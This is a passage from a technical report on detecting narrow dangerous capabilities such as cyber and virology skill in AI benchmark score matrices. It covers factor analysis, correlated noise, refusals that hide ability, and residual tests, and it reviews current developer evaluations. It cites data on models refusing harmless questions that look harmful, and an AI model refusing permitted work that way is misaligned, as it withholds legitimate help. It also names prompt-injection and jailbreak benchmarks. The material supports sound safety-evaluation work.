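The approximate factor model allows some dependence in the noise. Freyaldenhoven requires that, for each benchmark, the absolute covariances between its noise and the noise of every benchmark in the suite, itself included, sum to less than a fixed bound however large the suite becomes. Bai and Ng impose similar bounds across both benchmarks and models, so the noise of one model may also be related to that of a limited number of other models. They also require the noise to average zero at every value of the factors, so strong models, for example, can't have systematically lower noise terms than weak ones.

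These conditions rule out dependence that spreads to more benchmarks as the table grows, as when one grader marks a fixed share of all benchmarks, but they allow five hazard benchmarks to have perfectly correlated noise. If the noise has variance one, each benchmark's covariances, including its own variance, sum to 5 whether the suite has 40 benchmarks or 4,000. The correlation therefore counts as weak under the theory, even though an analyst would learn no more from those five tests than from one.

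Boivin and Ng say the bound is not a practical guide to how much correlation is acceptable. As a rough indicator, they divide the largest of these totals by the number of series. For the five hazard benchmarks in a suite of 133, that gives 5/133, or 0.04. The figure looks harmless because it describes the whole suite, but all the damage is in the hazard block. Strong correlation is also common. In Boivin and Ng's monthly economic data, 115 of the 147 series had errors that correlated above 0.5 with those of another series.

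### A shared error can look exactly like an ability

When a factor is very local, no analysis of the scores can separate it from correlated noise. Suppose an analyst has removed general ability, and the remaining scores on two virology benchmarks each have variance 2, with a covariance of 1. A virology ability with a loading of 1 on both tests, plus independent noise of variance 1, would produce these numbers. Without any virology ability, so would noise of variance 2 that correlates at 0.5 between the tests, perhaps because the same grader marks both. If the scores are normally distributed, both explanations imply the same distribution of scores, so testing more models wouldn't help distinguish them.

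Freyaldenhoven treats the number of factors in his model as an upper bound. He picks a minimum strength and moves every weaker factor into the noise. In a score matrix, that convention would count a real exploit-development ability as measurement error if only two tests measured it.

Adding more hazard benchmarks helps only partly. With four of them, a single shared factor implies that Cov(1,2) × Cov(3,4) equals Cov(1,3) × Cov(2,4), which the analyst can check. But if one grader marks all four tests and is more lenient towards some models than others, the scores would pass the same check, because that leniency is statistically a shared factor too.

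The eigenvalues don't help either. In the earlier example of 100 models and 40 benchmarks, an ability with a loading of 0.5 on four hazard benchmarks had a predicted eigenvalue of 2.80, slightly above the largest noise eigenvalue. Three benchmarks that share no ability, but whose noise correlates at 0.5, have the same predicted eigenvalue. (With unlimited models, both eigenvalues would be 2. For the ability this is 1 + 4 × 0.5², and for the noise it is 1 + 2 × 0.5.)

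### Models that make the same mistakes

The models in the rows of the table are also related. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models, 36 of them from Alibaba. Some models listed under different developers are related too. DeepSeek made some of its models on the list by distillation, which here means training Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen on another model's outputs. Several models from Nous Research and NVIDIA also have Llama in their names.

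*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers even when they had different developers and architectures, so errors may become more dependent as models improve.

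Later studies express this dependence as a number of independent models. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, combining the models reduces noise only as much as combining

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models did no better on tasks of the same kind. There are similar measurements for labelling products, in *SynthAVE* (2026), for forecasting, in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), and for finding software that uses cryptography, in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative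 LLMs* (2026).

| Source | Models | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | – | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula) |

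These correlations overstate the problem for a score matrix. Mistakes that every model makes lower a benchmark's average, and the analyst subtracts that average before looking for factors. The remaining problem is that related models make more similar errors than unrelated ones. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlate at 0.53 within a model family and at 0.34 across families. Removing the part that all models share leaves a within-family correlation of (0.53 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.29.

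Even a correlation of that size can distort a factor analysis, if it also holds for whole benchmark scores. If noise in the earlier table of 100 models and 40 benchmarks correlates at 0.3 within a model family, seven related models are enough to produce a component above the detection threshold, even though they have no special ability. If all 100 models belong to ten families of equal size, the largest noise eigenvalue rises from 2.66 to about 4.0, and the threshold for a narrow factor rises from 0.63 to about 1.7. The hazard factor in the example, with a size of 1, is then too small to detect.

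### Leaked questions, set-ups and graders

Benchmarks can have correlated noise because they share source material. If several cyber benchmarks draw on the same public write-ups of old vulnerabilities, a model that memorised those write-ups in training scores higher on all of them, and its residuals look like a cyber ability. This is one form of contamination, the presence of test material in training data. Contamination doesn't explain every shared error, however. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that excluding forecasting questions with possibly leaked answers left 414 of 568 questions and hardly changed the average correlation between models' errors, which went from 0.77 to 0.78.

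The tools and prompts around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, nearly doubled with a better set-up. If a tester uses one set-up for a group of agentic benchmarks, including cyber tests, a model gets the same advantage or handicap on all of them.

Output formats have a similar effect. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. In R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's behaviour is unsafe, and GPT-5 gave a valid verdict on only 20% of the records. InjecAgent tests whether agents resist instructions hidden in tool results. The share of valid outputs on it ranged from 39% to 100% across 22 models and correlated at 0.55 with the models' scores on knowledge tests. Noise that depends on ability in this way breaks Bai and Ng's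 requirement that noise average zero at every value of the factors, and adding models doesn't remove the resulting bias.

Graders are often language models. Kim and colleagues tested using one model's answers as the answer key for others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer, because the judge marked wrong answers it shared with them as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models. Using the same judge for every hazard benchmark could therefore lower the most capable models' scores on all of them. Sometimes, however, a shared grader has little effect. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72, after adjusting for knowledge, between resistance to jailbreaks and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Both tests use OpenAI models as graders, but replacing the AgentHarm score with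 a refusal rate judged by a Google model lowered the correlation only to 0.67.

### Refusals and safeguards

Refusals are the most serious problem for hazard benchmarks, since they can lower a model's scores on all of them at once without changing its scores on ordinary benchmarks. SecureBio encountered this problem when it compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with older models. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on a test of molecular biology methods and more than 90% on a test about dangerous human pathogens. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen questions. On the pathogen questions they answered, both older models scored higher than the new one, which refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%.

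Testers usually either count a refusal as a wrong answer or drop the question, and neither method measures the model's ability accurately. Suppose half the questions on a test are routine and half are close to misuse, and a model could answer 80% of the routine questions and 40% of the others, or 60% overall. If it refuses every question that is close to misuse, it scores 40% when refusals count as wrong and 80% when those questions are dropped.

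Without assumptions about how a model would have done on the questions it refused, its score gives only a range for its ability. A model that refuses 35% of a test and answers 65% of the rest correctly could have an ability anywhere from 42% to 77%. For a model that refuses 90%, the range is 90 points wide. A model may also score below its ability for reasons other than refusal.

A model can also refuse and answer in the same attempt. On one agentic task, SecureBio found that the new model refused wholly or partly in 23% of attempts but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. The test conditions differed because OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for the new model, whereas GPT-5.4's results on a test of appropriate refusals included safety classifiers. SecureBio therefore drew no clear conclusion about how accurately the new model would refuse once deployed.

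The effect of safeguards would be easiest to see if a developer offered one underlying model in two versions. Suppose the public version has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and the version for approved organisations has none. Their rows in a score matrix should be nearly identical on ordinary benchmarks, and any gap beyond noise on hazard benchmarks would come from the safeguards. An analyst with only the public version's scores might conclude that its hazardous skills lag behind its general ability. With both versions in the matrix, one could look unusually safe and the other unusually dangerous, although their underlying ability is the same.

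Differences in how often models refuse can easily form a factor. Suppose models would answer 60% of hazard questions correctly if they never refused, and the share they refuse has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models. Counting refusals as wrong then moves each model's hazard scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the noise is 2.2 points, as on the coding benchmark in the invented table, the factor has a loading of about 5.5, in units of noise, on every hazard benchmark.

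Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a refusal factor in eight safety benchmarks. They used item response theory, which applies the S-shaped curve of Epoch's index to single questions instead of whole benchmarks, to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. One version of parallel analysis supported two factors and another supported three, so the researchers are confident only that there are at least two.

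They call the first factor refusal strictness. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward models for refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless questions that look harmful. So models that refuse dangerous requests also tend to refuse innocent ones. The study measured behaviour on safety tests, so it doesn't show how far refusals lower scores on tests of hazardous skill. But many virology troubleshooting questions are legitimate and look dangerous, and strict models probably refuse more of those too.

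A single strictness number per model is a useful summary of how models differ, but correcting hazard scores with it would leave some of the dependence in place, because a model can be stricter about one kind of request than another. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the HarmBench answers of 81 models. They predicted held-out answers better with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material than with any single dimension. Copyright was the most distinct, which makes sense because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. Direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, but separating them still improved the predictions slightly, even without the copyright items.

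### The named test with correlated noise

When the noise on k benchmarks has pairwise correlation r, the average of k residuals has variance (1 + (k − 1)r)/k instead of 1/k. For five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the standard deviation is 0.77 instead of 0.45. The shift needed for an expected z-score of 3 rises from 1.34 to 2.32 noise standard deviations. By Kohli's formula, the five benchmarks are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones.

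| Noise correlation | Shift needed, 5 benchmarks | Shift needed, 20 benchmarks | Limit with unlimited benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 1.99 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 2.17 | 2.12 |

Quadrupling the number of hazard benchmarks halves the required shift when the noise is independent, but lowers it by only 6% when the noise has a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more benchmarks of the same kind cannot bring the required shift below 2.12. Detecting a model nine times out of ten requires a shift of 3.3, compared with 1.9 for independent noise.

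An analyst who doesn't know about the correlation gets too many false alarms. An average residual of 1.34 looks like a z-score of 3, which should occur by chance about once in 740 tests. If the noise correlates at 0.5, the true z-score is 1.73, which occurs about once in 24. When the noise is independent, the stricter threshold of 3.7 keeps the chance of any false alarm among 100 models near 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, that chance rises to about 80%, assuming one model's noise is unrelated to another's.

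### Leaving out a model, or a whole developer

Analysts often check a result by leaving out one model at a time. Wang and colleagues did this with 18 models, using scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and two knowledge tests. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance, and AgentHarm's loading had the opposite sign from the other four. The sign stayed the same in 17 of the 18 analyses that left out one model, and in 7 of the 8 that left out all of one organisation's models.

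The exception was Meta. Its three Llama models had the three lowest scores for recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge (0.04, 0.11 and 0.28) and three of the four lowest on InjecAgent. Two of them were also among the three safest on AgentHarm. Leaving out one model at a time understates how much the result depends on the Llama family, because at least two Llama models with similar profiles always remain in the table. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have found a factor, and parallel analysis on the ranked scores kept none.

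They had also noticed an apparent trade-off in their first seven models. Models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to carry out more of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven from these 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so the original result needs no special explanation. Even the 18-model correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which organisation's models were left out.

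A larger sample of 41 models from 12 organisations suggests that safety behaviour often depends on the developer. Among organisations with at least three models, after adjusting for knowledge scores, the developer accounted for over half of the variation in ranks on jailbreak resistance and about a third on avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Safeguards can therefore affect a block of the score matrix made up of one developer's models (rows) and the hazard benchmarks (columns). A new dangerous ability that first appears in one developer's models would form a block of the same shape.

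### False factors and hidden ones

Suppose 90 of 100 models have filters that lower their scores on five hazard benchmarks by two noise standard deviations, and the other ten have no filters. After an analyst subtracts each benchmark's average, the unfiltered models are 1.8 standard deviations above zero and the filtered models are 0.2 below. This difference of 2 is well above 1.2, the difference at which principal components start to reflect an ability that ten models have. The analyst would report a hazardous ability in the ten unfiltered models, even if all 100 models were equally skilled.

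The opposite error, missing a real capability, is more dangerous. Suppose a model's ability on a hazard benchmark rises from 40% to 80% between versions, and the developer adds safeguards that make the new version refuse half the questions at random. If refusals count as wrong, the score stays at 40%. Developers decide on safeguards partly by testing for dangerous abilities, so the models with the most dangerous abilities may well have the strictest filters, which would make those abilities harder to detect with factor analysis.

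Both errors can arise in the example with four hazard benchmarks and a loading of 0.5 if refusal strictness has a loading of −0.5 on the same benchmarks. Ability and strictness then contribute a combined variance of 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation across models. If ρ is 0.8, the combined variance is 0.4, below the detection threshold of 0.63, so a factor that would have been detectable without refusals disappears. If ρ is zero, the combined variance is 2 and the analyst finds a clear hazard factor, but half of its variance comes from differences in how readily the models refuse.

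## How should a suite be built and analysed so that a narrow capability shows?

The methods for finding a narrow capability in a score matrix differ mainly in what the analyst must know beforehand. Methods that require more knowledge can find weaker effects, but only effects the analyst thought to look for.

| Method | What the analyst must know in advance | What the method can find |
|---|---|---|
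| Principal components with parallel analysis | Nothing | Factors that stand clear of the noise |
| Freyaldenhoven's eigenvector-based estimator | How weak a factor is worth keeping | The number of factors above that strength |
| ℓ1-rotation | The number of factors, and that some affect only part of the suite | Which benchmarks each local factor affects |
| Group factor model | Which benchmarks belong together | An ability shared within a group, and each model's value on it |
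| Residual test | Which benchmarks measure the hazard, and which model is in question | Whether that model is better at the hazard than its general ability predicts |

### Using eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues

A factor with small loadings on every benchmark can have the same eigenvalue as one with large loadings on a few. Freyaldenhoven tells them apart by measuring how concentrated each component's loadings are. His preferred estimator has three steps:

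1. Compute more principal components than the table is likely to have factors.
2. For each component, average the z largest squared loadings, where z is close to the square root of the number of benchmarks. Square this average, divide it by the average of all the squared loadings, and multiply by the eigenvalue.
3. Divide each component's result by the next one's, and keep every component up to the largest ratio.

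A component's squared loadings add up to its eigenvalue, so the result of step 2 simplifies to

B × (average of the z largest squared loadings)².

For 133 benchmarks, Freyaldenhoven's formula gives z = 10. The first three rows below ignore noise, and the last two are predictions for a table with 84 models.

| Factor | Eigenvalue | Result of step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of 5 on all 133 benchmarks | 3,325 | 83,125 |
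| Loading of 5 on 12 benchmarks | 300 | 83,125 |
| Loading of 5 on 2 benchmarks | 50 | 3,325 |
| Loading of 1.5 on 2 benchmarks | 7.4 | about 45 |
| Noise alone | 5.1 | about 5 |

The estimator's main advantage is that it gives the factor on twelve benchmarks the same result as the general factor, whose eigenvalue is 11 times larger. But Freyaldenhoven built it to count only factors above the square-root rate. If the table contains the general factor and the one with a loading of 1.5 on two benchmarks, the largest ratio comes right after the general factor, so the estimator discards the narrow factor even though its eigenvalue is visibly larger than the noise.

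However, the cut-off applies only to very large tables. With loadings of 5 on the same two benchmarks, the largest ratio comes after the narrow factor, so the estimator keeps that factor.

In simulations with 300 variables, 500 observations and six factors worth keeping, Freyaldenhoven's estimator found the correct number of factors 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the best established method based only on eigenvalues. With 100 variables and 100 observations, which is closer to the size of a score matrix, no method ever found the correct number. Freyaldenhoven's estimator found fewer than two factors on average, although even the most local of the six affected about 16 variables.

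### Rotating towards sparse loadings

Even after an analyst has settled on a number of factors, the components may mix them. Suppose a cyber ability has a loading of 5 on two benchmarks, and a virology ability has a loading of 5 on two others. The two components could easily be a general-looking one, with loadings of 3.54 on all four benchmarks, and a contrast, with 3.54 on the cyber pair and −3.54 on the virology pair. Both descriptions fit the scores equally well, and the squared loadings add up to 50 for each component and each true factor. But the absolute loadings add up to 14.1 for each component and only 10 for each true factor.

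Freyaldenhoven's ℓ1-rotation uses this difference by searching for the mixtures of components with the smallest sum of absolute loadings (the ℓ1-norm), while holding the sum of squares fixed. Mixing two sparse sets of loadings nearly always fills in the zeros, so the sparsest mixtures should be the original factors. The older varimax method instead favours large loadings, and Freyaldenhoven found that it performed worse in simulations.

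The simulation used 2,000 tables like the earlier example, each with 207 variables and two factors. The average similarity between true and estimated loadings, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.78 for the components before rotation and 0.99 after.

The rotated loadings also provide a test for local factors. The analyst scales each factor's loadings so that their average square is one, then counts those smaller than 1/ln(B). The test indicates a local factor if any factor has many more small loadings than normally distributed loadings would produce by chance. With B = 207 variables, the cutoff is 0.19 and the count must reach about 46. Each true factor has no effect on 87 variables, and the test detected local factors in all 2,000 tables. The same test finds none when applied to the unrotated components. When Freyaldenhoven made both factors affect every variable, the test correctly found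 no local factors.

On real data, the rotation can recover groups that nobody specified. Freyaldenhoven applied it to the daily returns of 272 stocks from five markets. Each of the eight principal components loaded on most of the stocks. After rotation, one factor was concentrated on Middle Eastern stocks, two on American stocks and one on British stocks. Another loaded most heavily on oil and mining companies around the world.

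Benchmark answers seem to have a similar structure. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits factors to single questions from six benchmarks and finds that the loadings fall into blocks that largely follow the benchmarks. For example, questions from GSM8K dominate a factor for quantitative reasoning, and questions from TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, dominate another. Sparse loadings are therefore a reasonable assumption, although a block that matches one benchmark may reflect that benchmark's format as much as an ability.

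The rotation can only rearrange what the components contain, so in hazard testing it can't recover a factor that they have lost. Freyaldenhoven's guarantee therefore requires every factor to affect a constant share of the columns.

Two narrow factors can also be hard to separate if they affect nearly the same benchmarks. In one of Freyaldenhoven's calculations, two factors share 300 variables, and the second also affects some extra ones. Identifying the first factor takes about 11 extra variables when the loadings are centred on zero, but about 44 when most loadings are clearly positive, as benchmark loadings usually are. Similarly, an exploit-development factor would be hard to separate from an agentic-coding factor if nearly every coding benchmark also involved exploits.

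Finally, knowing which benchmarks a factor affects doesn't reveal how strong each model is on it. Let λ(b) be the loadings on general ability f and γ(b) the loadings on a narrow ability u. The rotation can identify γ, but not λ, because general ability affects every benchmark and so has no zeros to find. If the analyst's estimate of the general loadings is λ + aγ for some number a, the scores fit just as well, because

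λf + γu = (λ + aγ)f + γ(u − af).

The estimated narrow ability is then u − af, which underestimates u for the most capable models if a is positive. A developer deciding whether to release such a model needs to know u.

### Naming the hazard group in advance

Group factor models avoid much of this searching by using labels. Economists use them when they know, for example, which country each series comes from. In a suite, the analyst would put the cyber benchmarks in one group and the virology benchmarks in another before fitting anything. The score of model m on benchmark b in group j is then

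x(m, b) = λ(b)f(m) + γ(b)u_j(m) + e(m, b),

where u_j is an ability that only the benchmarks in group j measure. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a version for AI benchmarks called a bifactor model, in which each benchmark is a group of questions with its own factor. The model requires the group factors to be uncorrelated with general ability. *AI Cartography* doubts that real abilities are separate in this way, but the requirement is useful here because it makes u_j the part of a hazardous skill that general ability doesn't predict.

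Each group needs at least three benchmarks. Suppose an analyst removes the effect of general ability from the scores on three cyber benchmarks, and what remains has covariances of 2 (first and second), 3 (first and third) and 6 (second and third). Each covariance is the product of the two benchmarks' loadings, so the square of the first loading is 2 × 3/6 = 1, and the three loadings are 1, 2 and 3. Two benchmarks give only one covariance for two unknown loadings, so many pairs of values fit.

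Labels help most in a large suite. With 100 models, four hazard benchmarks with loadings of 0.5 were detectable in a suite of 40 but disappeared in a suite of 400. If the analyst uses the other 396 benchmarks only to estimate general ability and looks for the narrow factor in the four hazard columns, the detection threshold falls from 2 to √(4/100) = 0.2. The factor's size is still 1, so it is now easy to detect. Its estimated values would correlate at about 0.69 with the models' true abilities, close to the 0.71 possible with known loadings. (The formulas are only rough for four columns.)

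Even with labels, a shared grader or refusal policy would still appear as a group factor.

### A test for one new model

A group factor needs many models that differ in the hazardous skill, so it can't provide much warning about the first model to have it. For that, the analyst can test the new model directly:

1. Before seeing its scores, choose the hazard benchmarks, the tools and number of attempts, and the result that will count as an alarm.
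2. Fit the general factor to the ordinary benchmarks only, using earlier models.
3. For each hazard benchmark, fit a line or S-shaped curve that predicts earlier models' scores from their general ability.
4. Leave out one whole model family, repeat steps 2 and 3 without it, and predict its hazard scores. Average the family's residuals over the hazard benchmarks. Do this for every family, and calculate the standard deviation of the averages.
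5. Average the new model's residuals over the same benchmarks, and divide by that standard deviation.
6. Compare the new model's actual hazard scores with an absolute danger threshold as well.

Step 2 leaves out the hazard benchmarks because the new skill could otherwise raise the estimate of general ability, which would hide part of the skill. Step 4 prevents related models from predicting one another. It also averages the residuals before measuring their spread, so that the spread includes any errors the hazard benchmarks share. If the new model is more capable than all the earlier ones, the analyst should also predict each family only from older models. Otherwise, the spread will reflect predictions within the range of the data, which are usually easier than predictions beyond it.

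The invented table in the first section can illustrate the calculation if we treat each model as a family and Model D as the new one. Model D averages 58 on the six ordinary benchmarks. A line fitted to the other five models predicts a score of 29 on exploit development, and Model D scored 39, so its residual is about 10 points. Predicting each of the other five models from the remaining four gives a typical error of 3.5 points, which puts Model D 2.8 standard deviations above its prediction.

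If the standard deviation were known exactly, a residual this large would occur by chance about once in 390 tests. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only five errors, the rate is closer to once in 50. This is weak evidence, especially since Model D was singled out as the most unusual of six models. A second exploit-development benchmark would help a lot.

The number of families matters even in a large table. If the spread were known, the analyst would need a result of 3 to keep false alarms at about one in 740. When the spread must be estimated from the families, the required result rises to about 3.3 with 30 families, 4.1 with ten and 6.6 with five. A hundred models from five developers may therefore be a poor basis for judging a new model.

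The procedure can't detect a capability that none of the benchmarks measure, or one that rises exactly as general ability predicts. Suppose a new model's general ability predicts a jump from 40% to 80% on a virology test, and it scores 80%. The residual is zero, but the model may now be able to help someone do serious harm. Step 6 is necessary because the absolute score is what matters in this case.

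A gradual change can also go undetected. If analysts refit the prediction line after every release and cyber skill rises slightly more than predicted each time, each new model looks normal compared with the last few. Keeping an older line for comparison would reveal the drift.

### What is worth adding to a suite?

Developers and testers have limited budgets, so they need to know which additions help most. The table starts from 100 models, 35 ordinary benchmarks and five hazard benchmarks. Every benchmark has a loading of 5 on general ability. One new model is better than expected on every hazard benchmark. The entries show how much better it must be for a residual test to give an expected result of 3, or for principal components to start to respond. The unit is the noise standard deviation of a hazard benchmark on which models score about 50%.

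| Suite | Residual test, independent noise | Residual test, hazard noise correlated at 0.3 | Principal components, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 360 more ordinary benchmarks | 1.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 15 more hazard benchmarks | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 300 more ordinary models | 1.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Original, but models score 95% on the hazard benchmarks | 3.1 | 4.6 | 8.2 |

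Once a suite has a few dozen benchmarks, adding unrelated ones barely helps it detect a narrow capability, because they improve an estimate of general ability that was already good enough. Haznitrama and colleagues make a similar point, arguing from their single factor that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. The extra benchmarks don't harm a residual test, but with them principal component analysis needs a much larger effect to detect the capability.

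Extra hazard benchmarks help a lot only if their errors are independent, so building five cyber tests in different ways is probably better than building 20 from one template.

The largest differences in the table come from the difficulty of the hazard tests. If models score 50% on these tests instead of 95%, testers can detect an effect less than half as large. Testers need to have harder tasks ready before the current ones saturate, and to have already run several existing models on both sets so that they can fit the prediction line.

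Adding models helps mainly if they come from new families; more versions of the same few models would add little. The residual test's entries in the table don't change with 300 extra models because the table assumes the spread is known. In practice the spread has to be estimated, and models from new developers would make that estimate more reliable.

Refusals can lower a model's hazard scores below its true ability and cancel all of these gains. Testing a version that doesn't refuse can therefore help more than adding any number of questions.

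Such versions exist for some models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A suite should take its hazard scores from Mythos. Mythos may still refuse some requests, so its scores are a lower limit on the model's skill.

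### How developers and institutes test now

Developers and government institutes choose the hazards first and test for each one, as the UK's AI Security Institute does with its cyber ranges, rather than looking for hazards in the factors of a score matrix. Developers then compare the results with thresholds described in words.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It based its risk tests on the Mythos version, not on Fable, which has stricter safeguards.

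Outside testers work in a similar way. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) tested it for one hazard, the automation of AI research and development. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this partly on the model's results on a task about training a small language model quickly, and partly on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate this research, but said it was uncertain.

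Developers have good reasons to work from named hazards. Their thresholds describe what a person could do with the model, which a factor value doesn't. Anthropic based its CB-2 threshold on expert talent because it considers such talent the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Tests for named hazards also work when only one model has the skill. And a test that is easier than the real task can rule out a danger, since a model that fails it is unlikely to manage the real task.

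That last argument works only for models that fail. Critics of developers' 2025 reports pointed out that models often scored well and that developers rarely explained why those results still indicated safety. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests in its report. OpenAI concluded that the model was close to its threshold for high risk but had not crossed it, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion.

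The critics also argued that developers often underestimated their models' abilities by testing them with weak tools or too few attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with a better set-up, the score on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. A residual test therefore needs the same strong set-up for every model.

The newer reports contain more evidence, but it is still hard to tell what would count as crossing a threshold. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams to work on difficult scientific scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

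The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model did not reach CB-2, but asks what number would have shown that it had. He expects some future model to bring a step change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation of its argument about misaligned models, which is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

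A residual test could answer part of Mowshowitz's question. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days looks large, but with only two models we can't tell how much of it to expect from general progress. If Anthropic had run the same exercise on models from several families, it could compare the new result with a trend and the known spread around it. That would be expensive, because each result requires teams of people and expert graders.

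Someone would still have to decide what to do about an unusual residual in a model below the danger threshold. A June 2026 LessWrong post, *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, argues that a single final threshold makes caution harder, because any missing piece of a capability counts as evidence that the model has not crossed it. The post proposes intermediate levels, with triggers that developers commit to in advance, so that partial evidence leads to escalation unless someone can justify not escalating. A residual above a fixed value on named cyber tests could be one of these triggers. It would not show that a model is dangerous, but it could require developers to run harder tests and to test a version without refusals before release.
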